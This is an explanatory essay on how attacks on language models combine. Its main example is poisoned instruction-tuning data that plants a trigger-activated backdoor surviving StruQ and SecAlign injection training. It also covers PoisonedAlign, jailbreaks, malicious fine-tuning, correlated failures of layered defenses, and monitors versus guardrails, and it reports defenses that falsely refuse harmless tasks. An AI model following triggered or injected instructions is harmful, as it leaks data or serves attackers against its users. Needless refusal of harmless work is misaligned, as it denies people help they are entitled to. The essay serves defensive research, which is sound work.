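# When one class of attack disables the defenses built against another

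## Classes of attack on AI systems and what it means to chain them

An attack on an AI system is a deliberate attempt to make it do something its developer or user does not want, such as leaking a private document or helping with a crime. Most recent research concerns attacks on large language models, the programs behind chatbots and software agents, which learn from large bodies of text and respond to whatever text they receive. Researchers have mostly studied these attacks one kind at a time. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) names three major threats to language models: jailbreaks, prompt injection, and poisoning with backdoors. It describes the defenses under headings that mostly match a single threat. A developer who works through such a list ends up with several safeguards, each tested separately. Those test results can be less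 reliable if an attacker can use one kind of attack to disable the safeguard against another.

Attacks on AI systems can usefully be sorted by entry point, the place where the attacker gets material into the system. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes attackers by four capabilities: controlling some of the training data, changing the model itself, altering the documents and web pages the model reads while running, and sending it queries. These closely match the four main attack classes. NIST adds that AI is also software and inherits the weaknesses of ordinary software, which gives attackers a fifth entry point.

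*A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (Xu and Parhi, 2025) instead groups attacks by the phase of a model's life. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), which compares 44 earlier taxonomies, standards and labeling schemes, groups them by how the attacker constructs the text. Entry points matter more here because a defense usually guards only one of them.

### Five ways into an email assistant

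Suppose a small company sells an email assistant. The company downloads an open model, trains it for office work on a public dataset of instructions and answers, and connects it to customers' mailboxes, where it can summarize messages, draft replies and forward mail.

**Training data.** The company did not write its training examples and has not read them all. In data poisoning, an attacker places samples in a model's training data to make the trained model misbehave in a chosen way. *Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes two realistic routes. An attacker can publish a large, mostly sound dataset with a poisoned portion on an open platform, or can sign up as one of the outside workers who label data for a developer. Poisoned samples often plant a backdoor, which is misbehavior that appears only when the input contains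 a chosen signal, called the trigger. The assistant might summarize mail correctly for months, then receive a message that contains the trigger and do whatever it commands. Xu and Parhi list normal performance on clean input among the marks of a well-made backdoor, so ordinary quality testing is unlikely to reveal one. Searching for odd words can also miss a backdoor, because triggers can take other forms. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports triggers made of long text templates, topics, and cues that cross from one language to another.

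Developers can check that downloaded data matches the cryptographic fingerprint its publisher released, and they can filter out suspicious samples. A match shows only that nobody changed the data after the publisher fingerprinted it, so it doesn't help if the publisher is the attacker. Filtering works only to the extent that poisoned samples look different from clean ones, and Chen and colleagues designed theirs so that a common filter for statistically improbable text would tend to let them through.

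**Fine-tuning access.** Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a much smaller dataset. The company lets large customers fine-tune the assistant on their own correspondence so that its drafts match their house style. A malicious customer can use the same service to train the model to stop refusing harmful requests. Li and colleagues use "fine-tuning attack" broadly enough to include the poisoned dataset described above. The entry points differ, however, because data poisoning relies on the victim to train on the attacker's samples, while in malicious fine-tuning the attacker starts the training job or alters the model's weights directly.

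A company offering such a service usually screens the uploaded examples and tests the model afterwards. Screening relies on harmful training data looking harmful. Li and colleagues found that even benign samples can weaken the safety behavior of a model that already follows instructions, so a customer's upload could pass inspection and still do damage.

Prompt injection hides instructions in content a model reads, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. NIST gives the example of a message that causes a model in an email client to forward certain mail to the attacker, and another that gets the model to send copies of the message to everyone in the address book. This works because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel, and nothing in the format stops a sentence in an email from working as a command.

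One common defense is injection training, as in StruQ and SecAlign. Developers show the model many inputs with planted instructions and train it to answer the original instruction instead. The model has already learned to follow instructions from an earlier dataset, which the developers assume was clean. Other developers add detectors, or restrict what the assistant is allowed to do regardless of what it reads. Damianakis and Psounis note that OpenAI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre have both publicly described prompt injection as a problem that can be contained but not solved.

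**The user's prompt.** A jailbreak is a prompt a user writes to get a model to answer requests it is meant to refuse. For example, an employee of one of the customers asks the assistant for a letter that will trick pensioners into revealing their bank details. The assistant refuses, and the employee rewords the request until it complies. Here the user is the attacker, whereas with a planted email the user is generally the victim. The first defense is refusal training, and NIST describes two ways around it. The attacker can phrase a request in a way the safety training didn't cover but the model still understands, or can exploit a conflict between the model's training to be helpful and its training to be safe.

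Many developers therefore add a content classifier, a separate model that reads prompts or answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are a prominent example. A classifier is useful only if it can interpret the text it receives, including disguised text that the main model can decode, and its own training was sound. NIST warns that classifiers can also be attacked and "may have correlated failures" with the models they monitor.

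**The program around the model.** The last entry point is the ordinary code that displays the assistant's replies, runs its searches and stores the setting that controls whether forwarding needs the user's approval. NIST points to programs that build commands from a model's output without human review. Engineers defend this code with patches, permissions and confirmation dialogs. All of these defenses depend on the model having no access to the controls. If the assistant can edit the file that holds its own approval setting, the dialog protects the user only as long as the assistant resists injected instructions.

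| Entry point | Typical attack | Usual defense | What the defense takes for granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Data poisoning, including backdoors | Fingerprint checks, sample filters | The publisher is honest; poisoned samples look unusual |
| Fine-tuning access | Training away refusals | Screening of uploads, tests afterwards | Harmful data looks harmful; the tests cover what changed |
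| Content the model reads | Prompt injection | Injection training | The model's earlier training data was clean |
| The user's prompt | Jailbreak | Refusal training | Nobody has altered the model since |
| The user's prompt | Jailbreak | Content classifier | The classifier can read the text; its own training was sound |
| The surrounding program | Ordinary software flaws | Patches, permissions, dialogs | The model cannot change the controls |

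Several defenses in the last column depend on a defense in another row having worked. Training against prompt injection depends on the training-data defenses having worked, refusal training depends on nobody having abused the fine-tuning service, and the approval dialog depends on the assistant ignoring commands in email.

There is some direct evidence that defenses are as narrow as they look in the table. Li and colleagues found that a defense built for one phase of fine-tuning (before, during or after) rarely worked against attacks from another. This doesn't show that one attack disables another's defense, and their results varied a good deal by model. Some weight-editing attacks that worked on older models had no effect on newer ones, and a backdoor meant to carry over between languages failed entirely on the small models they tested.

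### What an attack success rate measures

Developers usually state the strength of a defense as an attack success rate, the share of attempts, or of test requests, on which an attack achieves its goal. This rate depends on how a person or program judges each attempt, and the criteria differ. Chen and colleagues, for example, count an injection as successful if the answer to the injected instruction appears in the model's response. The choice of attempts matters as much. Damianakis and Psounis found that only about 2% of the distinct entries in two public prompt-injection competitions had achieved their objective, but that figure is a poor guide to the chances of a patient attacker who can keep trying.

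In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) treat an attack success rate as an estimate of a probability. That probability is defined only relative to a threat model, which states the attacker's assumed goals, knowledge, access and resources. For jailbreaks, they write the threat model as (s, D, C), where s is the success criterion, D is a distribution over harmful requests, and C is the conditions of the attack, including the attacker's resources and information. In their account, two rates can be compared if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing and both tests measure them validly.

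The same reasoning applies to injection. Suppose the company sends its assistant a thousand emails with planted instructions and ten succeed. The resulting 1% is an estimate for attackers who can send email to an assistant with a clean model. If the attacker can also tamper with the training data, C changes, and the 1% no longer estimates the risk or even sets a lower or upper limit on it. Anyone who cites the figure in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a stated setting, would have to say which C it applies to. Chouldechova and colleagues leave out attacks that need the model's weights or a fine-tuning interface because these require a different setup.

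### Where injection ends and jailbreaking begins

The boundaries between the classes are disputed, especially between prompt injection and jailbreaking. Willison (2024), the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", complained that people keep using it when they mean jailbreaking. Under his definitions, reproduced in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, prompt injection requires an application that joins a developer's trusted instructions to someone else's untrusted text, while jailbreaking targets the safety filters built into the model itself. Damianakis and Psounis draw a similar distinction and conclude that the two overlap without either containing the other. Getting a support bot to reveal its confidential instructions is an injection that breaks only the application's rules, while getting forbidden content out of a model that has no developer's instructions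 is purely a jailbreak.

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, treats jailbreaking as essentially a subset of prompt injection, according to SC Media. NIST classifies jailbreaking as a direct prompting attack, in which the attacker is the system's main user, but also lists it among the techniques available to someone who plants text in a web page.

If every jailbreak is an injection, then an attack that combines the two stays within one class, and some chains that appear to cross classes do not. Sorting attacks by entry point gives a usable rule. An instruction inside an email belongs with content the model reads, while the same words typed by the user belong with the user's prompt. This rule separates texts that may be identical word for word, but it matches where developers actually place their defenses.

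### Stronger attacks and two kinds of chain

In the email company example, an attacker finds that the assistant ignores planted instructions. The attacker rewrites the message until a version works, perhaps using a program that tries thousands of variants. This is a stronger attack of the same class, not a chain. If the attacker designed it with knowledge of the defense, researchers call it an adaptive attack, and its success shows that injection training was weaker than its test results suggested.

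In a chain, one step removes or weakens a defense so that a later step succeeds. All the steps can belong to one class. NIST describes multi-stage injections, in which a first planted instruction sends the model to another page that holds further instructions. A short, bland email might pass the company's detector and lead the assistant to a web page that the detector never scans. The attacker gets around two obstacles using only content the assistant reads, and a red team (people or programs that attack a system on its owner's behalf) could find the whole route by testing for injection more thoroughly.

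A cross-class chain has steps in different classes, and more thorough testing of one class may never find it. Chen and colleagues built one. The attacker first poisons the data on which a developer teaches the model to follow instructions; the developer then applies injection training in good faith; later, an injected instruction arrives together with the trigger. The attacker's aim is a model M that behaves as follows on an input x:

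- M(x) = a response to the injected instruction, if x contains the trigger;
- M(x) = a response to the user's instruction, otherwise.

A tester who does not know the trigger sees only the second line. The company could send its assistant a million planted emails without the trigger and correctly record an attack success rate close to zero.

Some sequences of attacks resemble this but are less serious. They are not chains in the strict sense, because the first attack only delivers the second and does not disable a defense. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) treats injection and jailbreaking as successive steps. Injection gets the attacker's text in front of the model, and jailbreaking gets past a boundary that would otherwise block the request. The injection may carry a jailbreak, but it need not damage any defense on the way. Similarly, an attacker might use a flaw in a mail server to slip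 a message into a customer's mailbox. This involves two classes of attack, but the message still has to get past the assistant's injection training without help from the first attack.

One can often tell the two apart by delivering the second step by legitimate means, without the first, and measuring its success rate again. The smuggled message should work about as often when it arrives as normal email, because the server flaw only delivered it. The email with the trigger should mostly fail against an assistant trained on clean data, and the drop in its success rate is the poisoning's contribution.

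The experiment's result is harder to interpret when a defense covers only some entry points. If the company's content classifier scans what users type but not attachments, a jailbreak hidden in an attachment succeeds where the same text typed by a user would fail, even though nobody has tampered with the classifier. The company can fix that by having the classifier scan attachments too. A backdoored model is harder to repair because the fault lies in the weights and the company may not know it is there.

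## Why defenses tested one at a time can fail together

Because individual defenses are imperfect, developers usually use several. The email company might filter incoming messages, train its model to ignore planted instructions, and have a second model check each reply before it is sent. Engineers call this defense in depth. The argument for it is that if layer i misses an attack with probability m_i and the layers fail independently, an attack gets past all n layers with probability m_1 × m_2 × … × m_n. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out this arithmetic and includes the complaint that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth."

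The share of attacks that gets through several layers of defense depends heavily on whether the layers fail independently. Suppose each of three layers misses 10% of attacks. If they fail independently, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, so 0.1% of attacks get through. Now suppose there is also a 5% chance that a single event has disabled all three, such as the company training every model in the stack on the same poisoned dataset. The share that gets through becomes 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 5.1%, roughly fifty times as much. Even if each layer missed only 1% of attacks, the total would still be 5.0%.

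Reliability engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event disables several components that were meant to back each other up, as when a flood reaches both the main pump and the spare. They often measure this with a beta factor, the probability that a failure in one component has a cause that also disables the others. In the invented example, each layer fails 14.5% of the time (the 5% event, plus 10% of the remaining 95%), and the shared event accounts for about a third of those failures. A tester who measured each layer separately and multiplied the three 14.5% failure rates would predict that 0.3% of attacks get through. The true figure is still 5.1%, and the tester could not detect the gap from the three separate measurements.

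For two layers that see the same input, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact joint failure rate:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the layers' individual failure rates, and ρ is the correlation between their failures. When ρ = 0, the joint failure rate is the product p₁p₂. If two layers each fail 10% of the time, a correlation of 0.5 raises the joint rate from 1% to 5.5%.

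Correlations of about that size occur even when nobody is trying to exploit them. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) ran 1,119 proposed actions by software agents through several safety checks, which should have blocked 560 of them. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of the 560. If their misses were independent, 1.1% would have gotten past both judges, but 5.2% did, which implies a correlation of about 0.43. Using a second judge from another vendor didn't clearly help. Pairing one of the judges with 174 fixed text-matching rules worked much better. The pair missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent.

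So adding a different kind of mechanism seems to help more than adding another copy of the same kind, though Yang cautions that there was too little data to establish that the rules and the judges fail independently. The rules also missed 53% of actions from a field they did not cover, and a layer that misses that many adds little protection even if it fails independently. Some of the overlap between judges also comes from cases that are hard to judge. Yang's estimates of the share of overlap due to hard cases range from 32% to 62%, depending on the method.

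### Swiss cheese and an attacker who chooses

The best-known picture of layered defense comes from the psychologist James Reason, who compared each barrier to a slice of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, and an accident happens when the holes in all the slices line up. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, an article on how the metaphor is used in medicine, describes the holes as opening and closing at random, and emphasizes randomness over deliberate action. That suits a hospital, where giving a patient the wrong drug is an accident.

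Unlike a random hazard, an attacker looks for a way through the defenses. Suppose, again with invented figures, that there are a thousand ways of wording a planted email and exactly one passes all three of the company's layers. A wording chosen at random gets through 0.1% of the time, but an attacker who finds the one that works gets through every time. In general, a well-informed attacker faces the defenses' highest failure rate on any route, rather than the average over all routes that a random hazard faces. Alotaibi and Ahmed trace this point to 2004 work by Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, which applied the theory of redundant components to security and treated the adversary as the common cause of failure.

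The staged attack STACK breaks a safeguard pipeline one stage at a time, so an attacker doesn't have to find a single input that defeats every defense at once. An attacker with access to training data can also create a weakness that didn't exist when the engineers combined the defenses.

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured what layering buys against attackers who adapt. They put seven published jailbreak safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small and weakly protected open model, and searched for prompts that would get it to answer 100 harmful requests. With no safeguard the search succeeded on 74%. One safeguard, a separate classifier with 8 billion parameters, cut this to 3% by itself, and the full stack of seven reached 2%. The other six show more about combination because they left room for improvement:

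| Estimate for the six weaker safeguards together | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Product of the six separate rates | 14% |
| Requests on which all six had failed when attacked separately | 47% |
| Measured, attacking the assembled stack | 57% |
| Best single safeguard | 65% |

The 14% figure, calculated from the published rates, is far too optimistic, partly because it counts the model's own refusals six times. The more careful estimate of 47% was also too low, and the error was in the same direction in every comparison where enough attacks got past the stack to compare.

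The safeguards' failures were correlated mostly because they all protected the same model, Vicuna, which was easy to get some requests out of and hard to get others out of. No pair of safeguards failed together detectably more often than two separate runs of the same attack succeeded together on the undefended model. The kind of attack also mattered. A filter for statistically unlikely text blocked every prompt with one well-known type of machine-generated suffix but none of the fluent prompts. All of these attacks are jailbreaks, so the experiment did not directly test attacks from different classes, but it does undermine the practice of multiplying the safeguards' separate failure rates to estimate how often they fail together.

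### What a test on a clean system leaves out

A chain creates its common cause deliberately. To see what this does to a test result, let q be the probability that an earlier attack has corrupted a defense. Let a be the attack success rate when the defense is sound, and b the rate when it is corrupted and the attacker makes use of the corruption. Then

overall risk = (1 − q)a + qb

The three-layer example was this formula with q = 0.05, a = 0.001 and b = 1. For a planted backdoor, take as an illustration a = 0, b = 0.98 and q = 0.02. The risk is 0.98 × 0 + 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196, just under 2%, for a defense with a perfect test record. (Chen and colleagues, who built the poisoned-data chain against injection training, measured b on real models.)

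More testing of the same kind will not bring the 2% down. A million failed attacks on a clean assistant would put a below 3 in a million with about 95% confidence, but a was already contributing nothing to the 2%. Rewriting the formula as a + q(b − a) shows two ways to lower it. The company can make corruption less likely, which lowers q, or choose defenses that stay nearly as effective when something else has been corrupted, which shrinks b − a.

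The 2% is also an average that few attackers face. It applies to someone who emails the trigger to randomly chosen assistants, 2 in 100 of which are backdoored. An attacker who planted the backdoor knows it is there and has the trigger, so q is 1 and the success rate is b, or 98%. Anyone without the trigger succeeds at a rate of roughly a. Even an attacker who poisoned a public dataset and doesn't know which companies used it can find out by sending each assistant one email with the trigger.

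### Defenses that depend on the model and defenses outside it

The size of b − a depends heavily on where the defense sits. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) models this for agents that read email and web pages and can send messages, edit files or change industrial settings. It compares two kinds of defense against prompt injection. Guardrails depend on a model behaving as instructed: a warning in the agent's instructions, marks around untrusted text, or a language model asked to detect injections. Monitors are ordinary code outside the model that checks each action it proposes. The strictest monitor allows only actions that the user's task requires.

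The agent was simulated, with a formula for how likely it is to obey a planted instruction. The researchers varied one number in it, the model's baseline susceptibility, and counted how often a single disguised injection succeeded:

| Baseline susceptibility | Warning in the prompt | Marks plus detector | Strictest monitor | Monitor plus human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 (very resistant) | 2.2% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
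| −1.1 (default) | 27.3% | 6.7% | 4.2% | 1.3% |
| 0 | 52.9% | 14.7% | 6.0% | 1.9% |
| 4 (very susceptible) | 98.2% | 37.9% | 7.7% | 2.0% |

The warning goes from nearly always working to nearly always failing. The monitor's failure rate also rises, but it levels off at 7.7%, or one task in thirteen. In that task, the user has authorized the agent to write a status report, and the attacker gets it to write a false one. No check on whether an action is permitted can stop this, because the agent is permitted to write the report.

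They also simulated a fully compromised model, which always obeys the attacker and tries every attack available to it. All three guardrail stacks failed 100% of the time. The strictest monitor let through 23% of attacks, none of them in the most severe category. Adding guardrails to the monitor cut the success rate of single disguised attacks from about 4% to 0.3% but did not change the 23% rate for the compromised model. A simple list of permitted tools also sits outside the model, but it failed in 92% of the compromised-model runs because an attacker can do a lot of damage by using a permitted tool with the wrong recipient.

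Most of these numbers come from simulation, and some follow almost directly from the setup. The researchers defined the compromised model to obey with probability 1, so guardrails that work by persuading it had to fail. The strictest monitor permits exactly the actions that the scoring program counts as authorized, and Aljumaily and colleagues acknowledge that its low failure rate partly follows from this design. I give more weight to the smaller tests on two real open models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and 156 attacks for each defense. With the strictest monitor in place, the two models proposed the attacker's action in 64% and 84% of attacks, and the monitor let it through in 1.3% and 7.7% of attacks.

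The real models also contradicted some of the assumptions. The warning barely reduced obedience in the smaller model (from 67% to 65%) but reduced it substantially in the larger one (from 86% to 55%). In the simulation, persistent attackers eventually beat every guardrail stack, but on the larger model the marks and detector together blocked every attack, even when the researchers projected the results to ten attempts. The attacks in those tests were fixed in advance, and nobody had corrupted either model, so the simulated 100% remains untested. The structure of the argument still carries over. A guardrail's success rate depends on the particular model and its condition, whereas a monitor's limit comes mainly from its policy and code.

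### Precedents in image classification

Researchers met this problem earlier in programs that classify images. The main threat there was the adversarial example, a picture changed too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make the program mislabel it. Researchers studied poisoned training data separately. In *A Tale of Evil Twins*, Pang, Ji and colleagues (2019) optimized the two attacks together and found that each made the other considerably more effective.

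The clearest case of poisoning aimed at another attack's defense involves certified defenses, which come with a mathematical guarantee. In randomized smoothing, the program adds random noise to an image many times, classifies every noisy copy and returns the most common answer. If that answer wins by enough, no change to the image smaller than a certain radius can alter it. The radius is

r = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

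where σ is the amount of noise, p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the most common answer and the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve. A clear winner gives a large radius.

Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2020), in *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?*, reduced the radius by making imperceptible changes to training images of one class, leaving the labels correct. They chose the changes by solving one optimization problem inside another. The inner problem imitated the victim's robust training, and the outer problem adjusted the images to shrink the resulting model's radius. In the worst case, for ships in the CIFAR10 image collection, the average radius fell from 0.52 to 0.06. Across the main experiments, which covered three training methods and two image collections, the average radius fell by about 25% to 89%.

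Poison designed for ordinary training cut an ordinary model's accuracy on ships from 93% to 0.4%, while the accuracy of a model trained with noise fell only from 88.8% to 88.4%. Because the poison wasn't designed for training with noise, this result doesn't show that certified defenses resist poisoning in general.

The formula for the radius still holds for the poisoned model, but the radius is smaller, and the share of ships that the model classified correctly with any guarantee dropped from 86% to 27%. Unlike with a backdoor, a developer with a clean set of test images would notice this damage without knowing any trigger.

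Defenses can also interfere with each other when no attacker is involved. *Unintended Interactions among Machine Learning Defenses and Risks* (Duddu, Szyller and Asokan, 2023) reviews how seven defenses affect eight risks in classifiers. For instance, training on adversarial examples makes it easier to tell whether a person's record was in the training data, because the model memorizes altered versions of its training records and then responds differently to those records than to new ones. Removing outliers from the training data helps against poisoning, but the retrained model memorizes other people's records instead, which exposes them.

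They conjecture that overfitting and memorization explain most such interactions, and they use this idea to make rough predictions. They list the factors that a defense changes, such as how far training examples lie from the boundary between classes, and check whether each change makes a given attack easier or harder. When some changes make the attack easier and others make it harder, predicting the overall effect requires expert judgment. They found that nobody had studied 14 of the 56 combinations of defense and risk, and they tested two of those 14.

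It can be hard to guess whether a defense against one class of attack will help or hurt against another. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) summarizes several experiments as finding that models hardened against some adversarial examples may become more vulnerable to backdoors. Yet in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021), a backdoor that worked 100% of the time after ordinary training worked at most 5% of the time after adversarial training. Results on image classifiers are weak evidence about language models, which have different defenses and for which a "small change" to an input is defined far less precisely. But they do show that a defense's performance against one class of attack is a poor basis for assuming it will help or hurt against another.

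### How often chains work

This theory does not show how often chains succeed. The formulas work with any values of q, b and ρ, and the results above are alarming because of the values chosen. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) lists as an open question whether the protective layers around AI agents fail independently enough for defense in depth to provide real assurance.

Multiplying probabilities can also hurt the attacker, who needs every step of a chain to succeed. Suppose, once more with invented figures, that a poisoned dataset has a 5% chance of ending up in some company's training run, the backdoor has a 50% chance of surviving filtering and later training, and the trigger then works 98% of the time. The whole chain succeeds about 2.5% of the time, so a simpler attack may well be a better use of the attacker's time. But publishing a dataset takes little effort, and an attacker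 who makes fifty independent attempts with the same odds has about a 71% chance that at least one succeeds.

The value of q is particularly hard to estimate because victims who never notice a backdoor can't report it. Researchers can measure b much more directly by planting the corruption themselves.

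## Experiments: poisoned training data against prompt-injection defenses

The clearest measurement of this kind comes from Yulin Chen's team, which used poisoned data to plant a backdoor. On most tasks, the backdoor survived later training against prompt injection almost intact. The reason lies in what the defensive training rewards.

### What StruQ and SecAlign train a model to do

Ordinary instruction tuning teaches a model to follow instructions wherever they appear in its input. In *StruQ*, Sizhe Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) identified this as a core cause of prompt injection and changed both the input format and the training. A program in front of the model puts the developer's instruction in one marked section and the untrusted text, such as an email, in another. It also deletes any copies of the section markers from the untrusted text, so an attacker can't forge a boundary.

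The model still has to learn what the sections mean. Sizhe Chen's team took a standard set of instructions and answers and left half of it unchanged. In the other half, wherever a sample had a data section, they added a second instruction to it, borrowed from elsewhere in the set. The correct answer remained the answer to the original instruction. If x is an input with an injected instruction and y_w is the answer to the legitimate one, training minimizes

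L_StruQ = −log p(y_w | x)

where p is the probability the model gives to that answer. In words, the training makes the wanted answer more likely despite the injection.

On two 7-billion-parameter models, StruQ cut the success rate of handwritten injections from as much as 96% to 2% or less. It was much less effective against injections written by a program that uses the model's internals to search for wording that works. Those still succeeded 58% of the time on one model and 56% on the other.

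Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, explain the gap by comparing language models with classifiers. In a program that chooses between two labels, making one label more likely makes the other less likely. A language model with a vocabulary of V words or word pieces can produce V^L different outputs of length L, so raising the probability of the right answer may barely lower the probability of the attacker's. SecAlign therefore shows the model both answers. With y_l as the answer to the injected instruction, it minimizes

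L_SecAlign = −log σ( β log[π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

π_θ is the model in training, π_ref is a fixed copy of it from before this training, σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β (set to 0.1) controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the copy. Each fraction measures how much more or less likely an answer has become since training began. The loss falls as the legitimate answer becomes more likely relative to the injected one.

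This is direct preference optimization, a common way of training models on human preferences. SecAlign needs no human judges because the borrowed instruction comes with its own answer, which serves as y_l. Against the strongest automated attacks, StruQ versions of two instruction-tuned models failed 27% and 45% of the time, compared with 1% and 8% for SecAlign versions.

Attackers who use only prompt injection can exceed these figures. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) presents attacks, designed around the model's architecture, that break defenses of this type. Those attacks are adapted to the training against injection itself, whereas a backdoor allows much cruder injections to work.

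### A backdoor that survives the defense

Yulin Chen and colleagues took three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, and trained them to do so on 100,000 samples, 2,000 of them poisoned. Each poisoned sample contained a second, harmless instruction marked by the trigger, and an answer that responded only to that instruction. The team then trained each model with StruQ or SecAlign on about 20,000 further samples.

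The table shows results for SecAlign, the stronger defense. The first figure in each pair is the highest success rate among five ordinary kinds of injection, and the second is the success rate for injections with the trigger.

| Injected task | Qwen2-7B | Llama3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output a phishing address | 0.4% / 97.8% | 0.0% / 98.2% | 0.4% / 97.8% |
| Write an advertisement | 1.8% / 100% | 1.4% / 100% | 1.8% / 50.0% |
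| Answer an unrelated question | 0.0% / 99.4% | 0.0% / 90.0% | 0.6% / 98.1% |
| Reveal a password the model was told to keep secret | 9.6% / 60.6% | 11.5% / 59.1% | 55.8% / 63.5% |

On the phishing task, the attack's success rate is at most 0.004 against a sound defense (a) and about 0.98 once an attacker has corrupted the defense (b).

Results on the other tasks varied more. With Mistral, SecAlign halved the backdoor's success rate on the advertisement task. Yulin Chen's team suggests that some of the defensive training samples resembled requests for advertisements, but did not test this. On the password task, Mistral followed ordinary injections more than half the time despite the defense, so the trigger added only about eight percentage points.

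StruQ did no better. On the phishing task, triggered injections succeeded 96% to 100% of the time after StruQ training. Three simpler defenses, which add warnings or repeat the user's instruction in the prompt, stopped none of these injections.

The backdoor had little effect on the models' general ability, lowering scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, by at most half a percentage point. A victim might still notice a problem, because the backdoored models almost never answered the user's question when the trigger was present. For example, an email assistant asked for a summary would return only the attacker's text.

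On Qwen2-7B, 500 poisoned samples worked about as well as 2,000. With only 100, triggered phishing injections succeeded about 70% of the time before any defense but about 7% after StruQ. This dependence on the number of samples also helps rule out the possibility that the trigger is simply an unusually persuasive piece of text, which should have beaten StruQ regardless of how many poisoned samples the model had seen.

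When Yulin Chen's team used the trigger to inject a harmful request, the backdoored Qwen model complied and the backdoored Llama model refused. These were single examples, but they suggest that a backdoor aimed at a model's training against prompt injection can leave its refusal training intact.

### Why the defense training misses it

The most likely explanation is that StruQ and SecAlign compute their losses over a fixed set of inputs, none of which contains the trigger. A clean model and a backdoored model that behave identically on those inputs have the same loss, so nothing in the objective favors the clean one. "Ignore instructions in the data section" and "obey instructions marked with the trigger" are compatible rules, and a model can learn both.

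SecAlign's training formula penalizes the model for moving too far from π_ref, a reference copy of the starting model, so that training doesn't damage useful skills. If the starting model is backdoored, the reference copy is too, and the penalty may make the problem worse by helping to preserve the backdoor.

This argument doesn't prove that the backdoor will survive, because neural networks often generalize beyond their training examples. A model that learns to ignore thousands of ordinary injections might also learn to ignore ones that contain the trigger. The result for Mistral's advertisements may be a partial example of this. A direct test would be to add the trigger to some of the defense samples and check whether the backdoor disappears, but the main experiments don't include one.

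Separate evidence suggests that injection defenses learn narrower rules than their developers intend. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied models trained on examples labeled benign or malicious. After such training, the models' rejection rate for harmless tasks rose from below 10% to as much as 90% when the task came late in the prompt, where injections usually sit. Adding one word or symbol common in attack data raised false refusals by up to 50%.

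These errors come from too much caution, whereas the backdoor exploits too little. Both are expected of a model that has learned what typical attacks look like. Such a model rejects harmless text that resembles the training attacks and may follow a malicious instruction with an unfamiliar marking. The link is indirect, though, because StruQ and SecAlign train a model to carry on with the user's task rather than reject the input.

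### PoisonedAlign: weakening a model without a trigger

An attacker can also use poisoned data to make a model more likely to follow injected instructions in general. *Enhancing Prompt Injection Attacks to LLMs via Poisoning Alignment* (Shao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called PoisonedAlign, which targets the stage at which developers train a model on preferred and rejected answers. Each poisoned sample joins two unrelated requests in the form of a prompt injection and labels the answer to the injected request as the better one. This reverses SecAlign's labels, swapping the preferred answer (y_w) and the rejected answer (y_l).

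The experiments used four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and 1,000 samples from each of two public preference datasets, plus poisoned samples equal to 10% of that number. The tests covered every pairing of a user's task with an injected task, both drawn from a set of seven that included spam detection and summarization. The stricter score measures how well the model completes the injected task while failing to do the user's.

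| Model | Strict score after clean training | After poisoned training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| Llama-3-8b-Instruct | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Gemma-7b-it | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| Falcon-7b-instruct | 0.40 | 0.51 |

These figures are for one of the two datasets, and the other gave similar results. The team trained GPT-4o mini through a commercial fine-tuning service with a simpler method, and the score rose from 0.40 to 0.60. Poisoned data modeled on one style of injection also made Llama 3 more vulnerable to other styles. Accuracy on standard benchmarks changed by no more than about two percentage points in most cases.

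The strict score somewhat overstates the attacker's gain. A looser score, which counts the injected task as done even if the model also does the user's task, rose only from 0.55 to 0.66 on Llama 3. Before poisoning, the model often did both tasks, so much of the increase in the strict score came from the model no longer doing the user's task.

Unlike a backdoor, the weakness PoisonedAlign creates needs no trigger. Anyone can exploit it, but the company can also find it much more easily, by running ordinary injection tests and comparing the results with those from a clean model. Backdoor detectors are less useful. Shao and colleagues tried two, and one flagged both the clean and poisoned models with almost identical scores. On a model poisoned through preference training, the other caught 98% of injections in one style but only 16% in the plainest style. It also flagged 81% of injections in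 the first style on the unpoisoned model, which suggests that it was reacting largely to the injection rather than the poisoning.

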